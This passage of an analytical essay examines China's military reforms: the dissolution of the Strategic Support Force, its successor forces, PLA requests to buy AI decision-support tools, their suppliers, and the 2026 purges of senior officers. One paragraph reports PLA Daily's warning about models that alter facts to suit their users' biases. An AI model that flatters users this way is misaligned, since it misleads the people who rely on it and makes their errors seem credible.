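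The study's most serious gap concerning the SSF is that it never identifies the force as a buyer. The SSF existed for about 16 of the 24 months studied, and many of the requests fit its work, such as tracking satellites, interfering with satellite communications and defending networks. But the services had their own jamming and interception units, and military institutes also make purchases. Probasco and colleagues also leave out references to the individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't look up which unit issued them. The requests are therefore good evidence of what the PLA as a whole wanted during the SSF's last years, but weak evidence about the SSF itself.

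At least one system had moved beyond the request stage. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", which a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed. It combines large language models with a virtual assistant to help plan tasks inside command information systems. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that also answers to the CMC, so the system is closely related to what the PLA was seeking. But it is a laboratory product, still far from a tool that staffs rely on in the field.

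### Who supplies the PLA

CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment in the 2020 contracts. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, although many had received money, staff or other help from the state. Only 8 percent appeared on US export control and sanctions lists. Some suppliers made a business of buying foreign data or components and reselling them to sanctioned Chinese military buyers, which suggests that the lists were easy to get around.

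CSET returned to the suppliers in September 2025 with *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou. The study draws on 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *In The News* page. That is about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. This comparison is fairer than one between contracts and requests, but the definitions still differ, so the true growth could be larger or smaller. Probasco and colleagues, two of whom worked on the supplier study, say it found a more diverse AI defense industry. They say the PLA has turned to commercial firms because the traditional defense conglomerates have struggled with the technologies that intelligentization needs.

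Many PLA requests still require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. The rule has exceptions, since some requests specify models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. DeepSeek trained its models on American hardware, and Probasco and colleagues also found requests for chips designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD. They conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA. The requests are evidence that Chinese military buyers wanted these chips, but not of how much worse off the buyers would be with Chinese ones.

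### Doubts about officers and doubts about machines

Any military with more sensors than analysts has a reason to want decision support, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine all use it. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA has an additional reason because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. In their summary, they write that the PLA "views" such systems as a way to make up for weak officers. Later they write only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for that purpose, and they cite an earlier essay by Bresnick as support, not the requests themselves. The softer claim is better supported. The officers' lack of combat experience also supports it. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so few serving officers have commanded troops in battle.

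Software could help an inexperienced commander by suggesting options and pointing out things the staff has missed. It could also lead to worse decisions, because an officer who has trouble forming a good plan will probably have trouble seeing the flaws in one the software suggests.

Chinese specialists also have doubts about these AI systems. Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), and the problems they raise include data, testing and trustworthiness. These problems are connected. A recognition system learns from examples, and most of the PLA's examples of foreign ships and aircraft come from peacetime, when crews have less reason to hide, jam or use decoys. Exercises can test the system only against an imitation of the enemy, so a commander has little basis for deciding how far to trust it. The PLA's lack of combat experience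 makes decision support attractive but also harder to build. The specialists also often point out that nobody can guarantee the security of the networks these systems would run on.

Experts who write about obstacles may be making a case for more funding, so their articles don't prove that the PLA is failing. Language models have also improved greatly since the review came out in June 2024, which must have made translating and sorting documents easier, but better models don't provide records of battles the PLA hasn't fought.

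In April 2026, PLA Daily urged the military to adopt AI faster after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which it called the first war to integrate AI into the whole cycle of operations, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. But two months later the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. If the PLA wants decision-support software because it doubts its officers, a model that agrees with whatever an officer already believes is worse than useless, because it makes the officer's mistakes seem more credible.

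In August Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, set out a more ambitious view in the journal China Military Science. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would then work out the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. Zhu regards cognitive warfare, the contest over what people perceive and decide, as the basis of advanced combat power. The proposed data collection and display closely resemble the data fusion requests of 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the PLA was still working towards these capabilities in 2026.

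A companion article in the same issue, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is more cautious. According to a second InternetUA account, they want people and machines to decide together, with algorithms helping commanders to process information and draw up their own plans. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "automating decisions" in a news summary could mean anything from ranking options to giving orders. PLA Daily has long assured its readers that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls this a promise that the newspaper "may no longer be able to keep". The requests that the PLA was willing to publish mostly fit the cautious version, since they are for software that finds, sorts, predicts and proposes.

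## Why the force was dissolved in 2024 and who took over its work

On 19 April 2024, Xi Jinping abolished the SSF and presented a flag to a new Information Support Force (ISF). The SSF's space department became the Aerospace Force, its network department became the Cyberspace Force, and its communications base became the ISF. All three now report directly to the CMC. As Dahm points out, the ISF took over only the communications part of the SSF. It is easily mistaken for the SSF's successor because the ceremony was about the ISF.

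The defense ministry described the new structure as four services and four "arms". The services are unchanged, and the arms are the three former parts of the SSF and the Joint Logistics Support Force, which dates from 2016. The SSF had the same grade as the services and theater commands, but the arms are one grade lower. The space and cyber departments already had that lower grade, so of the three former SSF parts, only the communications base rose in grade. Mulvaney notes in *The PLA's New Information Support Force* that PLA announcements follow a strict protocol order. The Aerospace Force comes first among the arms, so it appears to be the most senior.

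### Who does what now

Analysts infer the division of work mostly from what each part did under the SSF.

| New force | Came from | Probable work | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Force | Space Systems Department | Launching and controlling satellites, reconnaissance from orbit, physical attacks on satellites | Its role in crewed spaceflight |
| Cyberspace Force | Network Systems Department | Cyber espionage and attack, electronic warfare | Whether it keeps the 311 Base and its psychological-warfare work |
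| Information Support Force | Information Communication Base | Military networks, cyber defense, allocation of radio frequencies | Whether it also handles communications satellites, navigation and mapping |

Nobody outside the PLA seems to know which force now runs the communications satellites. Dahm says the Space Systems Department managed them under the SSF. Costello and McReynolds, writing in China Brief soon after the ceremony, expected the ISF to manage them. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, thinks the ISF may have taken over both communications and navigation satellites, but says this is unconfirmed. The work may also be divided, since one force can keep a satellite in orbit while another decides which units use its channels.

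It is just as unclear who took over navigation and mapping. Wuthnow cites Costello and McReynolds as saying that the ISF handles them, yet in their China Brief article they place the survey, mapping and navigation stations under the Aerospace Force. They also list crewed spaceflight among the Aerospace Force's missions. But according to Today.Az's *China removes 6 PLA officers, ex-financial regulator from national legislature* (2026), the commander-in-chief of the crewed program since 2022 was Xu Xueqiang, who headed a different organization, the CMC's Equipment Development Department. The Aerospace Force may therefore launch and track the spacecraft without running the program.

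The break-up kept the hackers who spy and the hackers who attack together in the Cyberspace Force, so the most convincing of the SSF's mergers survived. But the break-up separated the satellites from most of the signals interception. In the example of the destroyer, the image and the intercepted radar signal would now probably belong to two independent forces, with a third running the network between them. Before April 2024 the SSF's commander could in principle order the units collecting the image and the signal to cooperate, but now only the CMC and its staff have authority over both.

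### Why the SSF ended

The PLA gave no reason for the decision, which Wuthnow calls the only reversal of a military reform from Xi's time in power. It was probably not sudden. Dahm notes that the Pentagon was already using the names Aerospace Force and Cyberspace Force for parts of the SSF in 2023, and that Chinese-language media were speculating about a break-up by January 2024.

Costello and McReynolds argue that the SSF was likely meant to be transitional. In 2015 the space, cyber and communications units were not under a single organization, and the cyber units lacked the mid-level headquarters that an independent branch needs. The SSF took these units out of the old general departments, which reduced the army's influence over them, and gave them time to grow. They point out that the PLA never fixed the SSF's awkward grades and that its second round of reforms, from 2017 to 2019, mostly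 built up the separate branches. If the leadership already intended to split the branches, it had little reason to undertake a painful reorganization to integrate them.

All of this would look the same if the PLA had wanted the SSF to last but failed to make it work. Wuthnow objects that the PLA has never set up a major headquarters purely as a temporary arrangement, and that Xi's remarks at the SSF's founding suggest he hoped it would thrive in the long term. He also asks why space and cyber forces needed an incubator when the logistics force did not.

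These objections are reasonable but not decisive. The SSF had no clear precedent, and a leader opening a new headquarters would be unlikely to call it temporary. Logistics is also an old military function, so its units may have needed less help. Costello and McReynolds also make a more cautious argument, that the SSF's designers only allowed for the possibility that it would be temporary. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why the PLA decided to dissolve the force.

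Costello and McReynolds also think scandals in 2023 probably hastened the SSF's dissolution and may have prompted it. That February, the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon that had crossed its territory. Later that year, Xi dismissed his defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had been a senior SSF officer. The SSF's commander, Ju Qiansheng, also disappeared from public view amid rumors of corruption.

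Wuthnow replies that Li's offenses concerned a later job in equipment development. He wrote in April 2025 that Ju had reappeared and that the PLA had neither charged nor removed him. That point is now weaker, because China's legislature expelled Ju as a deputy in August 2026. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reported the expulsion and described Ju as a former senior officer. But the expulsion came more than two years after the break-up, so it is weak evidence of why the force was dissolved.

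Wuthnow's better argument against the scandal theory is that Xi kept the Rocket Force, which also had serious corruption. Xi's choice of leaders for the ISF counts against the theory too. Its first commander, Lieutenant General Bi Yi, had been a deputy commander of the SSF. Its first political commissar, the Party officer who shares authority with a commander, was General Li Wei, who had held the same post in the SSF. If Xi had dissolved the SSF because he distrusted its leadership, he probably would not have chosen two of its leaders to run the new force.

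According to Wuthnow, the SSF had become "a bureaucratic nuisance". Its headquarters added a layer of management without bringing the space and cyber forces together, and it made sensitive programs harder for Xi and other senior leaders to see. Wuthnow also considers it reasonable to speculate that SSF leaders failed to pass on important information about the balloon program and embarrassed Xi.

The SSF's internal divisions seem the most likely main cause, because they are better documented than any plan to make the force temporary. But they don't explain the timing, since they had existed from the beginning. The PLA could also have tried to fix the problem by giving the SSF's central staff a higher grade than the two departments. Dahm suggests that corruption, infighting and a wish for greater effectiveness may all have contributed. This explanation allows for a headquarters that had lost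 its purpose by about 2019 and its protectors in 2023.

Dahm also suggests that the ISF may be the PLA's response to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US military's effort to connect the information networks of all its services. That could explain why the communications base rose in grade, but not why the PLA dissolved the SSF, since it could have promoted the base within the SSF.

### What the Information Support Force is for

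At the ceremony, Xi called the ISF a "key support" for building and using the network information system. Wuthnow finds three priorities for the ISF in Chinese sources.

One problem is compatibility. Dahm cites a PLA senior colonel who complains that units share information poorly and that their hardware and software do not work together. The ISF's higher grade should help it obtain money and press for common systems. But the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force still outrank it, and Dahm mentions that services other than the SSF also had their own communications brigades. The ISF can propose a common standard, but it would probably need the CMC to impose one on a service that preferred its own equipment.

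Another priority is faster decisions. The same colonel claims that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and only 15 percent considering operational issues, and that a networked command system would reverse those proportions.

The processing would have to run more than five times as fast, which would save 42 minutes. The commander could spend all of that time thinking, and the cycle would still take an hour, or he could decide in 9 minutes as before and finish the cycle in 18. The claim could therefore mean better decisions or quicker ones, and a commander would have to trade some of one for the other.

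The colonel's figures are only an assertion. Wuthnow relays them without naming any wars or explaining how anyone timed the commanders. Networking alone also probably couldn't produce the change. A better network delivers more reports, and if people still have to read and compare them all, the process could take longer than 51 minutes. To get down to 9 minutes, the PLA would need software to do much of the sorting and combining.

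AI could do some of that work, but the link between AI and the ISF is largely Wuthnow's inference. He cites a Chinese article which says that network information systems can help commanders by analyzing data, predicting trends and evaluating plans. From this and the colonel's remarks, he concludes that "it would be logical to assume" that the ISF's upgrades are partly meant to bring more automation, including AI tools, into command. The assumption is sensible, since PLA writers have long associated such tools with intelligentized war. In the passages of Xi's instructions at the ceremony that Mulvaney translates, Xi talks about keeping information links open, integrating information and protecting it, but does not mention AI. The purchase requests of 2023 and 2024 show that the PLA wanted such software, but not that the ISF would run it.

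The remaining priority is to defend the networks from attack. Wuthnow suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the war in Ukraine drew the leadership's attention to this. He cites a Chinese defense-industry article on Russia's communications problems. According to the article, Russian forces left Ukraine's civilian networks standing because they needed to use them too, and so could not achieve information dominance. Poor communications also forced Russian generals to work near the front, where they became targets.

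A military that thinks in terms of systems confrontation has to expect attacks on its own links too. The ISF's defensive work is easier to establish than its role in AI, because the communications base was probably already doing that work.

### Oversight, sharing and the record to late 2026

Wuthnow doubts that the CMC can manage the new arrangement well. Xi chairs it only part-time, and Wuthnow saw little technical expertise among its other members. The reform also raised the number of services, theater commands and support forces directly under the CMC from 11 to 13. Wuthnow expects much to depend on the Joint Staff Department, the CMC's operational staff. He warns that without good central management, the support forces could become smaller versions of the SSF, each reluctant to report bad news.

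That concern looks more serious now than when he wrote. In August 2026 the legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state CMC, leaving only Xi and one other active member of the original seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Liu had been chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, which Wuthnow had hoped would provide coordination. In September the Party leadership expelled both men for bribery and forming cliques, among other offenses, as Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported. The department's officers may well carry on the daily work, but fewer senior generals remain to make the decisions that require their authority.

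His other doubt is about how scarce units would be shared. The Eastern Theater commander would lead a war over Taiwan, but the PLA centrally holds the space, cyber, information and logistics forces he would need. It does so because a crisis could come from elsewhere, or from several places at once. If tension with India rose during a campaign against Taiwan, the Western Theater commander would have good reason to ask for some of the same jamming units and satellite time, and the CMC would have to decide how much to withhold from the Taiwan campaign.

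The reform should make it easier for theater commanders to borrow support units. A theater commander used to deal with the SSF as an equal, with its own views on how to allocate its support. All four support forces now rank below him, so the PLA can write one procedure for borrowing from any of them. But central control gives each theater less chance to practice with these units in peacetime. A Chinese article from 2022, which Wuthnow reads as a preview of the reform, proposed that space, network and information units join ordinary combat forces at the tactical level. The 2024 reorganization put the headquarters of those units more directly under Xi, but it is unclear whether the units themselves are now better integrated with combat forces.

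The ISF's leadership has not lasted. In February 2026 the legislature removed Li Wei as a deputy, according to The Express Tribune's *China removes five generals from national lawmaking body* (2026). The report, from AFP and Reuters, calls him and two colleagues "current or former" commissars, so it is unclear when he left the ISF. On 29 October the Party's Central Committee confirmed his expulsion from the Party for serious violations of discipline and law. Its communiqué gives no posts, and the name is common, but this Li Wei appears among the officers whom the CMC had investigated. The communiqué does not specify what he did, or whether he did it at the ISF, at the SSF or earlier. The purge also reached the Cyberspace Force. Today.Az lists Zhang Minghua of that force among six officers whom the legislature removed in June.

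There is little public evidence of how well the ISF does its job. PLA commentators said in 2024 that the reform would "definitely help" the military meet its 2027 goal on time, but they would be expected to endorse it. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, which appears to be its latest annual one, described China's recent buildup as "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*), but that is a judgment on the whole PLA.

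*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws partly on firsthand accounts from foreign military personnel who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. These witnesses can learn a good deal from how a Chinese ship or aircraft behaves, but they can hardly see whether its headquarters can exchange data with another service. The strongest evidence on that question is still Xi's call in July 2026 for more work on the network information system, and the complaint in PLA Daily that November about data that did not flow.
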